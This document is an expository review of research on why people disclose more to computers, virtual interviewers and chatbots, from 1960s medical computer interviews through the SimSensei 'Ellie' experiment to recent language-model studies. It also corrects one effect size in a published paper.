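# Why people disclose more to machines that hold no power over them

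## What does it mean to say that a machine holds no power over the person who confides in it?

Self-disclosure is telling others personal information that one could have kept back. Bauer and Schiffinger (2015), in *Self-Disclosure in Online Interaction*, define it a little more widely, as what individuals communicate in words about themselves, including their thoughts, feelings and experiences. Since the 1960s, some doctors and psychologists have suspected that people disclose more to a computer than to a person. A common explanation is that the computer is harmless because it does not think badly of anyone and cannot have anyone hospitalized. These are two different reasons, and a person might care about only one of them.

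### What a human listener brings

A patient with suicidal thoughts is deciding whether to tell a clinician, who can write the answer into a record, call a relative or start a hospital admission.

Several things make it hard to confide in a clinician. One is the clinician's presence, a metre away, with a face that may change. Another is judgment: the clinician will form an opinion, and the patient may dread it. Psychologists call that worry fear of negative evaluation and measure it with a questionnaire. They call shaping one's answers to look good impression management. The clinician may also have ties to the patient's social circle, for example by treating the patient's husband or living in the same small town. The clinician also has power, meaning everything a listener can do to the speaker with what was said: record it, pass it on, report it, commit the speaker to hospital or withhold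 something.

Presence, judgment, social ties and power don't always occur together. A stranger on a train is present and may well judge, but has no ties to the speaker and almost no power over her. A clerk who reads a patient's file a month later and turns down her insurance claim has power over her but none of the other three. The difference affects when we should expect patients to disclose. A patient who keeps quiet out of shame should talk freely to a machine even if a doctor reads the transcript later, as long as she doesn't have to watch. If she keeps quiet because she fears being put in a locked ward, she should stop talking as soon as she learns that the transcript will be sent to anyone.

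In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues distinguish two of these parts, the "mere presence" of another person and the "mere belief" that somebody is observing and judging the answers at that moment. They don't treat what the listener can do afterwards as a separate part, and they attribute patients' silence about suicidal thoughts to stigma. Yet one of their examples is about power. They suggest that a cancer patient might hide her side effects because she worries that her oncologist will lower her radiation dose and the cancer will progress. She need not be ashamed of her side effects to fear that decision. Gratch and colleagues think that a virtual human, an animated character on a screen that talks with a person, could ease such fears. But if the virtual human passes her answer to the oncologist, the oncologist is as likely to lower her dose as before.

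### The first computer interviews

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the best-known early program that people could "talk" to. According to Slack's *Patient-Computer Dialogue*, it rephrased typed messages in words of similar meaning and replied in the manner of Carl Rogers's nondirective psychotherapy. Weizenbaum presented it as a tool for studying how people and machines communicate in natural language. Although ELIZA provides no measurement of candor, it shows that a listener can keep up its side of a conversation by doing very little.

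The medical work started separately, at the University of Wisconsin. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) describes a small laboratory computer programmed to ask patients about allergies. Questions appeared on a screen, the patient pressed one of four keys, and each answer helped determine the next question. The machine stored the answers on magnetic tape and printed the significant ones. According to Slack, patients gave the computer more relevant medical information than they had given their doctors.

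The first patient to try the program was an older man recovering from a heart attack. Slack (1998), in *Cyber medicine*, recalls that the man laughed, and that he praised and criticized the machine aloud in a way he would never have spoken to a doctor in a white coat. A doctor was in the room at the time, however, and the man revealed only his opinion of the program. He spoke without deference, but we can't tell from this whether he would also have revealed a secret.

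A 1968 study by Slack and Lawrence Van Cura, on how patients reacted to these interviews, came closer to the subject of secrets. Slack cites it for the observation that patients sometimes resist a difficult topic less when no clinician is there. He adds that some patients, even when eager for their doctor to know something, said they found it easier to tell the computer than to tell the doctor directly. This complicates any theory based on power, because the program printed a summary for the physician, who learned the information and had as much power as before. The computer spared patients from having to say it to the doctor themselves.

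Slack lists similar results from other groups. Patients in treatment for alcoholism found it easier to report heavy drinking to a computer than to a psychiatrist, and patients were more likely to tell a computer about impotence, a lost job or an attempted suicide. He also notes exceptions.

In 1973 the psychiatrist John Greist and colleagues, also at Wisconsin, tried a computer interview with 22 suicidal patients, who preferred it to talking to a physician. In a separate retrospective study, the program predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did, but the numbers may have been small. Time's *A computer may know* describes a comparison on 72 cases in which the computer correctly identified three patients.

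This work is weak evidence that people answer a computer more honestly about suicide, though later writers, including Gratch and colleagues, cite it for that claim. A program that asks everyone the same questions and weighs the answers by formula might predict better than a clinician even if patients told both the same things. The same ambiguity affects *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, by Levine, Ancil and Roberts. They had a computer and then a psychiatrist interview 102 patients admitted after deliberate self-harm, and the computer predicted suicidality better. But they also found that a patient's personality influenced how the psychiatrist judged the symptoms, which is a problem with the psychiatrist's interpretation rather than with what the patient disclosed. The patients in both studies had also already come to a clinician's notice as suicidal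 or as having harmed themselves, unlike the person in the office who has so far told nobody.

### The sealed envelope

Survey researchers had meanwhile found a way to hide answers from interviewers without a computer. Gratch and colleagues trace the method to Turner, Lessler and Devore (1992), in *Effects of mode of administration and wording on reporting of drug use*. An interviewer asks a question, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet, which goes into a sealed envelope so that the interviewer never sees the answer.

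Since at least the 1980s, the US National Household Survey on Drug Abuse had used a procedure meant to keep respondents' answers from the interviewer, which Harrell describes in *The Validity of Self-Reported Drug Use Data*. The interviewer came to the respondent's home and promised that neither the interviewer nor anyone else in the household would see the answers. The respondent filled in the sheets on illicit drugs, the envelope was sealed at the end, and the respondent could walk along to the mailbox to make sure nobody opened it. *Effects of interview mode on bias in survey measurements of drug use* (Rogers, Miller and Turner, 1998), which reanalyzes a randomized experiment from the survey's 1990 field test, reports strong evidence from earlier studies that self-completed questionnaires substantially improve the reporting of drug use.

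Because the envelope hides the answer from the interviewer, the interviewer cannot think less of the respondent for it or report it to the respondent's mother or the police. Gratch and colleagues read the envelope as removing only judgment, since the interviewer is still present and the respondent knows that somebody will eventually read the sheet. But suppose the patient with suicidal thoughts could seal her answer and post it to a statistician. Her clinician could neither judge her for the answer nor admit her because of it, so we could not tell from her candor which of the two had been holding her back. The clinician would also be unable to help her.

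Harrell also tested the limits of the envelope procedure by using it on people whose history she could check. In 1986, interviewers who did not know whom they were visiting questioned 67 people who had entered drug treatment within the past year. Almost half denied ever having had drug treatment. They were most willing to admit to marijuana and least willing to admit to heroin. The sample is small and unusual, because many of the addresses in the clinic records were vacant lots, office buildings or places that did not exist, and Harrell suspects that many clients had given false ones on purpose. Nearly half of those she reached had entered treatment through a court order, which gave them good reason to wonder who would open the envelope.

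### Thirty-nine experiments pooled

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, pooled 100 measures from 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each experiment asked for undesirable, personal or sensitive information and compared answers given on a computer with answers given in a face-to-face interview or on paper.

Weisband and Kiesler calculated an effect size, *d*, for each study by subtracting the comparison group's average disclosure from the average on the computer and dividing by the standard deviation. The mean effect size was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.39. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person at the computer disclosed more than about 63 percent of the comparison group did. The effect is real but modest, and it fell to 0.21 when Weisband and Kiesler dropped six outliers. Results also varied between studies far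 more than chance would explain.

The breakdown is more informative than the average:

| Comparison | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Computer against face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| Computer against paper form | 0.20 |
| Sensitive questions (health, crime, drug use and the like) | 0.35 |
| Less sensitive questions | 0.16 |
| Respondent alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| Other people present | 0.15 |

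Most of the computer's advantage over an interview seems to come from the absence of an interviewer, which a paper form also offers. The difference between being alone and having others present was only marginally significant. An effect of power is hard to identify in these results, because computer and paper forms can end up in the same file and give the same people the same grounds to act.

Weisband and Kiesler came closest to testing the effect of power when they compared different groups of respondents. They reasoned that prisoners, patients and others whose lives depend heavily on other people's decisions would feel most exposed, and so would gain most from using a computer. Medical and psychiatric patients did show a significantly larger effect than students (0.29) or other adults (0.16). This fits the case of a patient in a clinician's office, but Weisband and Kiesler cautioned that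 patients probably also had lower incomes, knew less about computers and had more experience of traditional tests.

The effect shrank over time. It was 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982, 0.28 from 1983 to 1986 and 0.44 from 1987 to 1991, and it was significantly lower in 1992 to 1994 than in either the first or the third of those periods. Weisband and Kiesler found the same decline when they looked only at sensitive questions or only at patients. There is little evidence that the effect shrank because people became less naive about computers. It was no smaller among students, who presumably knew computers better, than among other adults, and in earlier work that Weisband and Kiesler cite, computer scientists disclosed more than others. They suggest instead that newer software looked more like an ordinary paper form and so felt more like a test, but too few of the studies described their screens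 for anyone to check.

They also cite an experiment by Lee Sproull and colleagues, in which people revealed less to a computer "counselor" with a talking face than to one that used only text. A face adds a hint of company and judgment, but it gives the computer no power over the person. The result is a reason for caution about the later experiments with virtual human interviewers.

The computer's advantage seems to disappear when a human is at the other end, so typing alone does not explain it. *Reflecting on Connecting*, a meta-analysis of people talking to other people, found more disclosure face to face than through a computer, although the difference depended on the type of study and the measure. All these studies share a weakness, because counting admissions does not establish that they are true. Researchers usually assume that the higher figure is the more accurate one, which is plausible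 for drug use or suicidal thoughts, but they seldom check it against records as Harrell did.

### Confidentiality, anonymity and privacy

People who design interviews try to make disclosure safe in three ways, and everyday talk about "privacy" tends to run them together.

Confidentiality is a promise about what will happen to information that a known person has given. The clinician knows who is having suicidal thoughts and promises not to tell anyone. Such promises often have an exception for danger to life, which covers exactly what this patient is thinking of saying. Anonymity means that nobody can connect the answer to the person. If the clinician finds an unsigned note in the waiting room, she knows that somebody is in trouble, but she has no relative to call and nobody to admit. Privacy is control over who gets access to the information in the first place, including whether anyone overhears,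 watches or reads along. A patient who types into a hospital terminal behind a closed door, logged in under her own name, has privacy while she types but no anonymity.

Answers on the US military's official health questionnaire for returning troops go into a service member's health record, and *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) explains that troops see a positive screen as a threat to future postings and security clearances. For their research version, Lucas and colleagues changed all three protections at once by putting each participant alone in a private room, using a number in place of a name and promising confidentiality. An earlier study they cite, by Warner and colleagues, is more telling because it needed no virtual interviewer. Troops who filled in the routine checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the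 standard, named version recorded, and more interest in getting care. This suggests that troops held back on the named version out of concern for their careers. But anonymity also protects soldiers from being looked down on, so, like the envelope, it removes judgment along with power.

A promise of confidentiality can sometimes be enough for people to confide in a machine that their employer owns. Slack describes a health-screening interview that a Boston hospital ran for its staff on its own computer system. The interview was private and confidential. More than 3,200 employees completed it over nine years, and about half said they had sometimes wanted to tell the computer more than it asked.

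A machine's power over the person who confides in it is the power of whoever can get at the answers. The machine holds none only if nobody who could act on the answers will see them with the person's name attached. People can believe this when it is false. Weisband and Kiesler wrote of "an illusion of privacy" and of the impression that answers vanish into the computer, at a time when many employers already claimed the right to read whatever passed through their machines and courts could treat electronic forms as evidence. The same doubt applies to a chatbot if the company that runs it can read and keep the conversation. What people disclose depends on what they believe about their privacy, so a patient with suicidal thoughts will decide what to type based on what she thinks will happen to it.

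## Do people tell a virtual interviewer more than they tell a person?

The first computer interviews showed text on a screen. In the 2010s, researchers at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies built SimSensei, an interviewer with a face and a voice. It displays a virtual woman named Ellie, who asks questions aloud, nods while people answer, and says she is sorry when the answer is sad. The US Army and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded the study of Ellie described below. The researchers hoped to give people who avoid ordinary care both the anonymity of an online questionnaire and rapport, the sense that the other party is attentive and in tune with them.

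### One interviewer, two stories

Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 adults (149 men and 90 women) through Craigslist. Participants had to be between 18 and 65 and have adequate eyesight. Each participant talked to Ellie with nobody else in the room. The interview began with small talk about where the person came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with cheerful questions, such as what the person was most proud of.

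Before the interview, an experimenter told each participant one of two stories, chosen at random. In the first, Ellie was an artificial intelligence that recognized speech and used "a complex series of equations" to choose a response. In the second, Ellie was like a puppet, controlled by the experimenter's colleague, who would sit in another room, see and hear the participant on a screen, and pick from pre-recorded questions and responses. The experimenter assured both groups of anonymity.

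Software ran Ellie in some sessions and a hidden operator did in others, regardless of which the participant had been told. The operator decided when Ellie should speak, ask a follow-up question, offer sympathy or nod, and the software handled the details of each movement. The four combinations of what participants were told and who was in control let Gratch and colleagues separate the effect of belief from the effect of actual control. If software puts people at ease by the way it behaves, it should matter who is really in control, but if people relax because they think nobody is listening, only what they were told should matter.

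Gratch and colleagues excluded many participants from the analysis. They discarded 21 sessions because the operators found out which story the participant had heard, which they were not supposed to know. They also discarded everyone who, when asked afterwards whether a computer or a human had controlled Ellie, contradicted the story they had been told. That left 154 people, 77 for each story, so by subtraction about 64 people failed this check, more than a quarter of those recruited. The software broke down in nine further sessions, and eleven people did not complete the questionnaire on fear, so the statistics reported for that questionnaire cover 134 people.

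Excluding people who disbelieved what they were told makes sense in a study of the effects of belief, but it undoes some of the randomization. Someone who is told that a person is listening next door, and decides it must be a program, may be more suspicious than average or know more about computers. People who disbelieved one story may also differ from those who disbelieved the other. Gratch and colleagues report no analysis that includes the people they excluded.

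### Less fear, whoever was really in control

After the interview, participants rated their fear of negative evaluation on a questionnaire reworded to refer to the conversation they had just had. One statement was about fearing that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. A second questionnaire measured impression management by asking how far participants agreed with statements about themselves that few people could honestly agree with fully. A third asked how easy the system was to use. The average scores were as follows.

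| Measure | Told software | Told a person | Really software | Really a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 17.95 | 17.19 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 58.38 | 57.68 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 72.46 | 68.54 | 67.16 | 73.85 |

People who believed they were talking to software reported less fear (*p* = 0.03) and less impression management (*p* = 0.05, at the usual threshold). Whether software or a person actually controlled Ellie made no detectable difference to either score. Fear was slightly higher when software was in control, the opposite of what we would expect if software were soothing in itself.

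Participants did rate Ellie as clearly more usable with a human operator, which Gratch and colleagues attribute to errors made by the unfinished software. Those errors evidently did not make participants more anxious about being judged. The null result is not very precise, because only 57 of the 154 sessions had a human operator, and the standard errors allow for a true difference of a point or two in fear. But a null result is to be expected, because participants could only guess from Ellie's behavior who was in the other room.

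### The size of the effect

The paper prints an effect size of *d* = 0.75 for fear, which does not fit its other numbers. The two averages differ by 18.61 − 16.54 = 2.07 points, and their standard errors are 0.69 and 0.63. The standard error of the difference is therefore

√(0.69² + 0.63²) ≈ 0.93.

Dividing 2.07 by 0.93 gives about 2.22, and squaring that gives about 4.9. This matches the test statistic in the paper, *F*(1, 130) = 4.90, so the averages, the standard errors and the test all agree with one another. For two groups of about equal size, the effect size follows from the same statistic:

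*d* ≈ 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39.

The *d* of 0.75 is probably an error, because *F* would have to be about 18 to produce it with this many people. The same formula reproduces the paper's two effect sizes for usability, 0.30 and 0.52, and comes close for impression management (0.33, where the paper gives 0.37).

Correcting the effect from 0.75 to 0.39 changes how this experiment compares with earlier ones. An effect of 0.75 would suggest that believing the interviewer was software made more difference than replacing a face-to-face interview with a computer, which had an effect of 0.62 in Weisband and Kiesler's pooled studies. The corrected effect is close to their overall average of 0.33, although they measured disclosure and this questionnaire measured fear. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that the average participant who believed the interviewer was software was less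 afraid than about 65 percent of those who believed a person was listening. An effect of 0.75 would have meant 77 percent. The corrected estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.05 to a little over 0.7.

### What people said and how they looked

Someone can feel unafraid to disclose something and still not disclose it. Gratch and colleagues concede that they relied only on people's own reports of how inclined they felt to disclose, and that more objective measures would be useful.

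A companion article from the same team, led by the social psychologist Gale Lucas and published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2014, found that participants who thought Ellie was automated were more open and, in video of their faces, showed more intense expressions of sadness. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that an outside observer rated each person's willingness to disclose from their answers to sensitive questions, such as how close they were to their families. Abrams (2014), in *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, gives two harder questions, one about something the participant felt guilty about and one about an event they wished they could erase from memory.

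These measures are more convincing than the questionnaires, since people probably find it harder to control their facial expressions than their answers on a five-point scale. The measures may not be independent, though. Someone who talks about a painful memory will tend to look sad while doing so, in which case the video and the observer's ratings reflect the same thing. The two papers also describe one experiment with the same 239 recruits, so the second does not replicate the first.

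Participants also talked to Ellie only once. Gratch and colleagues mention a dissertation by Vardoulakis in which people used a health-tracking system repeatedly. Their tendency to give flattering answers about themselves increased over time with a virtual human and decreased with a text-based system. If that holds generally, people are more candid with a virtual human like Ellie at the first meeting than they would be later.

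### "Virtual humans than actual ones"

Both groups in the experiment talked to Ellie, a virtual human, and nobody talked to a human interviewer face to face. The results therefore cannot show that people tell a virtual human more than they tell a person.

The university's publicity stated that conclusion anyway. Abrams, writing for the university, begins by reporting that patients confide more readily in "virtual humans than actual ones", but describes the two groups correctly later. A short news item from the institute itself, *Pacific Standard Features ICT Findings Showing People Disclose More* (2014), goes further and names "an actual human health professional" as the comparison. MD+DI (2014), a trade publication for the medical device industry, reported that patients were more honest with a virtual human than with "the real thing". Hatmaker, in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual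 doctor*, wrote that people were "far more likely to confide", which would overstate an effect of 0.39 even if the comparison were right. Pacific Standard explained the experiment well, but its headline was about doctors.

Rutherford (2014), in *Shy patients are more open about their health*, described the comparison between the two stories correctly but reported that both groups had met the fully automated Ellie. This omits the hidden operators, and so the evidence that the result depended on whether people believed Ellie was automated, not on whether she was. Rutherford also credited the result partly to removing the interviewer's presence, but neither group had an interviewer in the room.

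### Experiments with a real interviewer

Other researchers have made the comparison that the headlines described. The virtual human has mostly done no better than the person.

*Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned 235 people to a human interviewer, one of two animated virtual interviewers, or a recorded voice with no face. The woman or man who conducted the face-to-face interviews also supplied the voice for the other conditions and the facial movements used to animate the virtual interviewers. The questions covered alcohol, drugs and sex, along with habits that people like to exaggerate, such as exercise and going to religious services.

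Lind and colleagues examined the ten questions on which the human interviewer and the faceless voice had obtained different answers, generally because people told the voice more. On most of these, people also told the voice more than they told either virtual interviewer. Conrad, Schober and colleagues (2015), in *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, report that the study found few differences, if any, between the virtual interviewers and the human. The virtual interviewers' poor results are more telling because the human had done badly on these questions, which should have made the virtual interviewers look better.

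Pickard and Roster (2020), in *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, found the same pattern with open-ended questions, which are closer to what Ellie asked. They assigned 158 students to a human interviewer, a humanlike virtual one or a voice alone, and measured disclosure using the students' own reports and trained judges' scores. Students disclosed the most to the voice, and disclosure did not differ significantly between the virtual interviewer and the human. Pickard and Roster suggest that seeing a human face can inhibit disclosure, even when people know the face is a drawing.

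However, giving an interviewer a face does not always make people disclose less. *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior* (Kang and Gratch, 2014) compared a voice with two animated interviewers, one more realistic in its movements, and varied how much each interviewer revealed about itself. People disclosed more, at a medium level of intimacy, to the more realistic interviewer when it also revealed a lot. This result may differ from others because of what the researchers counted. A lively partner can get people to talk more about themselves without making it easier for them to admit to drug use.

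There is one experiment in which the human interviewer did clearly worse than the machines, and its machines were chatbots that exchanged typed messages. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, asked students about drinking, which the students considered sensitive, and about diet and exercise, which they minded less. The human interviewer was a 34-year-old man in professional dress with instructions to stay neutral. After excluding people who failed attention checks, Schuetzler and colleagues had 165 students, whose average answers were:

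| Question | Human interviewer | Chatbot | Online survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks in a typical week | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Days intoxicated in the past month | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Servings of fruit or vegetables yesterday | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Days exercised in the past week | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Students admitted to less drinking when the man interviewed them face to face, but their answers about diet and exercise did not differ significantly. Their actual drinking is unknown, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the face-to-face group drank that much less. An ordinary online survey did about as well as the chatbots, so the students' candor did not depend on talking to a chatbot.

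Students disclosed less when the chatbot was better at conversation. During the opening small talk, half of the chatbots replied to what the student had just said, and the other half gave stock replies. All of them then asked about drinking in the same words. Students with the more responsive version reported 2.6 days of intoxication, compared with 4.2 for those who got stock replies. Adding an animated face made no significant difference, but the face was a loop that did not react to anything. Schuetzler and colleagues think that a program that seems to understand people also seems to judge them. This casts some doubt on the idea behind Ellie, which was to add rapport to a computer interview without losing the anonymity.

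Some studies also cast doubt on how much it matters that people believe they are talking to a machine. Kang and Gratch describe a 2010 experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues in which people responded just as socially to a virtual character controlled by a human as to one controlled by software, as long as both behaved in a humanlike way. In *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, an earlier study by Kang and Gratch, participants talked to a possible flatmate, seeing either a real person on video or a virtual human that the researchers had introduced as standing in for a person. People talked more about themselves to the virtual human, and the socially anxious ones shared more with it than the less anxious did. Since those participants had no reason to think that nobody was listening, it seems they opened up more simply because they didn't have to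 look at a real face, or perhaps because they weren't seen by one.

### A psychologist against a program

Students and survey interviewers differ greatly from patients and clinicians. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) compared a female virtual agent with a male clinical psychologist who had more than ten years' experience. Each of 55 Japanese university students had a diagnostic interview with both, in random order. Few of the students were likely to be ill, and none regularly attended a mental hospital or counseling center.

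The students felt far more rapport with the psychologist than with the agent. They also told him more about past depression and about anxiety, especially social anxiety, and described these problems in detail. They disclosed roughly the same amount about drinking to both. But four students reported more severe eating disorder symptoms to the agent. One of them told it that she binged more than twice a week, but told the psychologist that she binged once in six months.

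The comparison had several weaknesses. The psychologist's interview was longer and more thorough and covered the student's whole life, while the program asked mainly about current symptoms. He would therefore have heard more about past depression even from students who were equally frank with both. The four students with eating disorders may have minded talking about their bodies to him because he was a man, not because he was human. The study also had only 55 participants, although the researchers calculated that it needed 98. Still, it does not support the claim that people generally tell a program what they would hide from a professional.

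In *Eliciting Information from Adults*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Otago in New Zealand, Hsu (2020) asked participants whom they would rather disclose to, and overall they preferred a human professional face to face to an avatar. A later summary by the University of Otago (2021) adds that this preference was very slight for depression and anxiety. Hsu also compared two avatars, a cartoon person and a moving sound wave similar to Apple's Siri. Participants preferred the sound wave for embarrassing topics, particularly sex. Stated preferences are weak evidence of what people will say in an actual interview, but the preference for the sound wave agrees with what Lind and colleagues and Pickard and Roster observed about faces.

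### Being watched and being in someone's power

The experimenter told half of Ellie's participants that someone in the next room would be watching and choosing the questions, and introduced her only as a colleague. She was a stranger to the participants, not their doctor, and was not described as having any authority over their treatment, work or family. No clinician took part. The participants had answered an advertisement and were playing patients at an intake interview.

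Gratch and colleagues also promised both groups anonymity and recorded both on video, and a human researcher went through the recordings afterwards. The groups differed in whether they believed somebody was watching at the time. The experiment therefore varied that belief, while the listener's power over them stayed the same and close to zero.

One participant who had heard the puppet story complained about the people listening in, "I don't even know these people," and would have said a lot more without them. The experiment established that a stranger's attention can be enough to make people hold back, even when the stranger has no power over them. None of the listeners could change participants' medication or telephone their relatives, so we can't tell from this experiment how much more people would have held back from someone who could. The institute's later interviews with returning troops,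 by Lucas and colleagues, involved people with more at stake.

Some participants may have thought the watcher had a little power. A person who hears a stranger describe suicidal thoughts can call for help, and a participant might have kept quiet to prevent that. Gratch and colleagues did not measure trust or privacy concerns, so their data cannot rule this out. The psychologist in Japan had more power than anyone else in these experiments, since he could diagnose the students and later recommended treatment to some of them. The students told him more about their depression than they told the program, perhaps partly because he could do something about it.

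## Does the effect hold for today's chatbots?

Most of the chatbots people now confide in have no face like Ellie's. People type messages to them, and the replies come from a language model, a program that has learned to write from vast amounts of text. In most experiments on such chatbots, people disclose about as much to them as to a person, and in some they disclose less. But hardly any of these experiments involved asking people to admit something embarrassing, which is where the older computer interviews did best.

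### One partner, two labels

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published an experiment on whether people benefit from talking to a chatbot about their feelings. A human typed the replies in every conversation because, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, no chatbot at the time could respond well to someone's troubles. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either a concern and how they felt about it or their schedule for the day.

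Participants who talked about their feelings came away more optimistic and felt better understood than those who listed their appointments. They disclosed as much and benefited as much whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. But the sample was only 98 people, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, a later article on companion chatbots. An experiment that splits 98 people into two equal groups has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.39, which is how much believing they were talking to a machine reduced participants' fear in the Ellie experiment.

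Ho cautioned that real chatbots might not do people as much good, because they could not yet respond as well as a human. Language models have since removed much of that limitation, so the result is more relevant now than it was in 2018. But Ho's Stanford University dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), complicates the result. Ho varied whether the partner validated or dismissed what people said. People's immediate reactions depended only on the response, but their disclosure and later well-being also depended on whether they thought the partner was a chatbot.

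Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, reversed Ho's deception by passing off a chatbot as a person. Each of 22 adults chatted with two chatbots that followed the same script and asked about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes the same study.

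People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. However, they expressed stronger emotions in their answers to D12 and rated it slightly friendlier. They did not trust either one significantly more. Dolan gives no effect sizes but quotes Guy Laban, one of the researchers, as saying that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude".

Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction alone changed how people behaved, whether or not they believed it. In the Ellie experiment, Gratch and colleagues excluded everyone who disbelieved the story, but doing that here would have left very few people to analyze. Every participant met both D12 and Sam, so they could easily guess that the researchers were comparing a "chatbot" with a "human". Some may have behaved as they thought the researchers expected, and an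 experiment with 22 people can't settle whether that explains the result instead.

Other humanlike features also affect what people disclose, though not always in the same direction. In Schlögl's *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), 178 people answered questions from a chatbot shown with a stylized photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. Asked about their greatest fear, people wrote longer and more detailed answers when the chatbot had the woman's photo. The photo did not move, which may be why it did not inhibit people as some of the animated faces did. In *How Personification and Interactivity Influence Stress-Related Disclosures to Conversational Agents* (2018), 441 people described a recent stressful experience to a survey, a plain chatbot or a chatbot with a personality. Those given the chatbot with a personality talked less about stress at home and more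 about money. What a machine is called may also matter. Cox (2025), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, cites a study of recommendation systems by Wang and colleagues in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant".

### Closeness to a partner who isn't there

A larger pair of experiments, from 2026, used replies written by a language model and measured how close people felt to their partner. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues recruited 492 students in Germany for an online version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering personal questions. Participants answered either eight small-talk questions or eight deeper ones, for example about their most treasured memory. After each question they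 answered, they read their partner's answer.

The partner's answers came from two sets written before the conversation began. Six students wrote one set in a laboratory. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the other in February 2024, after a one-sentence instruction to invent six students and answer as them. Participants' messages could not affect the replies, so this was less like a real conversation than Ho's experiment was.

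In the first experiment, Kleinert and colleagues told all 322 participants that their partner was human, even when it was an AI. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing among nine pictures of two circles, from barely touching to almost merged. After the deeper questions, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the human partners (3.85), an effect of about 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). After small talk, they felt slightly closer to the human partners, but that difference could be due to chance.

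The AI probably did better because its answers were more personal. Software classed 38 percent of the AI's words as self-disclosing, compared with 32 percent of the students', based on a count of words such as "I" and words about emotions and social life. Participants who read the AI's answers also used slightly more of these words themselves, although this result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.049).

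Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back because a listener may respond coldly or use what they say against them, risks that don't affect a program. The way they collected the human answers fits this explanation. They told the students in the laboratory that another person in the same room would read what they wrote, so the AI's answers were compared with those of people confiding in a stranger.

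The second experiment used only the deeper questions. It combined 164 people from the first experiment with 170 new ones. Kleinert and colleagues told the new participants that their partner was an AI. In both groups, about half the people actually read the AI's answers, and the rest read the students' answers.

| Measure | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness (1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
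| Length of all answers (words) | 198 | 182 |
| Self-disclosing words (percent) | 34.05 | 34.14 |

People who thought they were writing to an AI felt less close to it and wrote about 8 percent less. Both effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The proportion of self-disclosing words was practically the same, so people seem to have put in less effort without becoming more guarded.

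The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this, since people who believed their partner was an AI rated both sets of answers at about 3.7 (calculated from the paper's figures). But Kleinert and colleagues found no significant evidence that the label changed the AI's advantage (*p* = 0.155). It is safer to conclude that the AI label reduced closeness in general than that it canceled an advantage specific to AI.

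In everyday life, people usually know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. The fairest comparison is therefore between students' answers labeled as human, which scored 3.85, and the AI's answers labeled as AI, which scored about 3.7, and these scores hardly differ. A real chatbot might do better than this AI, which claimed a student's life and memories that readers who saw the AI label knew were invented. It might also do worse, since the studies reviewed in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* have found mixed results on whether people feel closer to a machine when it discloses something about itself.

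### The pooled results

The broadest evidence on disclosure itself comes from a meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) found 162 studies in which people dealt with either a person or an "agent" (a chatbot, virtual human or robot). The person and the agent had to play the same role and perform equally well, differing at most in voice and appearance.

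Nine of the studies measured self-disclosure. For these, Zhou and colleagues calculated an effect size, *g* (*d* corrected for small samples), of 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21, where positive values mean more disclosure to the agent. They also found that the results were about eleven times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one, which is stronger evidence of no difference than merely failing to find an effect.

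The interval excludes the 0.33 advantage that Weisband and Kiesler found for computers, and lies far below the 0.62 they found when comparing computers with face-to-face interviews. Zhou and colleagues required the partners to behave alike, so much of the older advantage may have come from how computer forms work rather than from people knowing they were dealing with a machine.

Even if the average effect is zero, people may disclose more to machines on some topics and less on others. Because results varied little from study to study, Zhou and colleagues did not examine whether disclosure depended on the topic or the setting. None of the 162 studies used generative AI, which today's chatbots run on, and most covered a single meeting.

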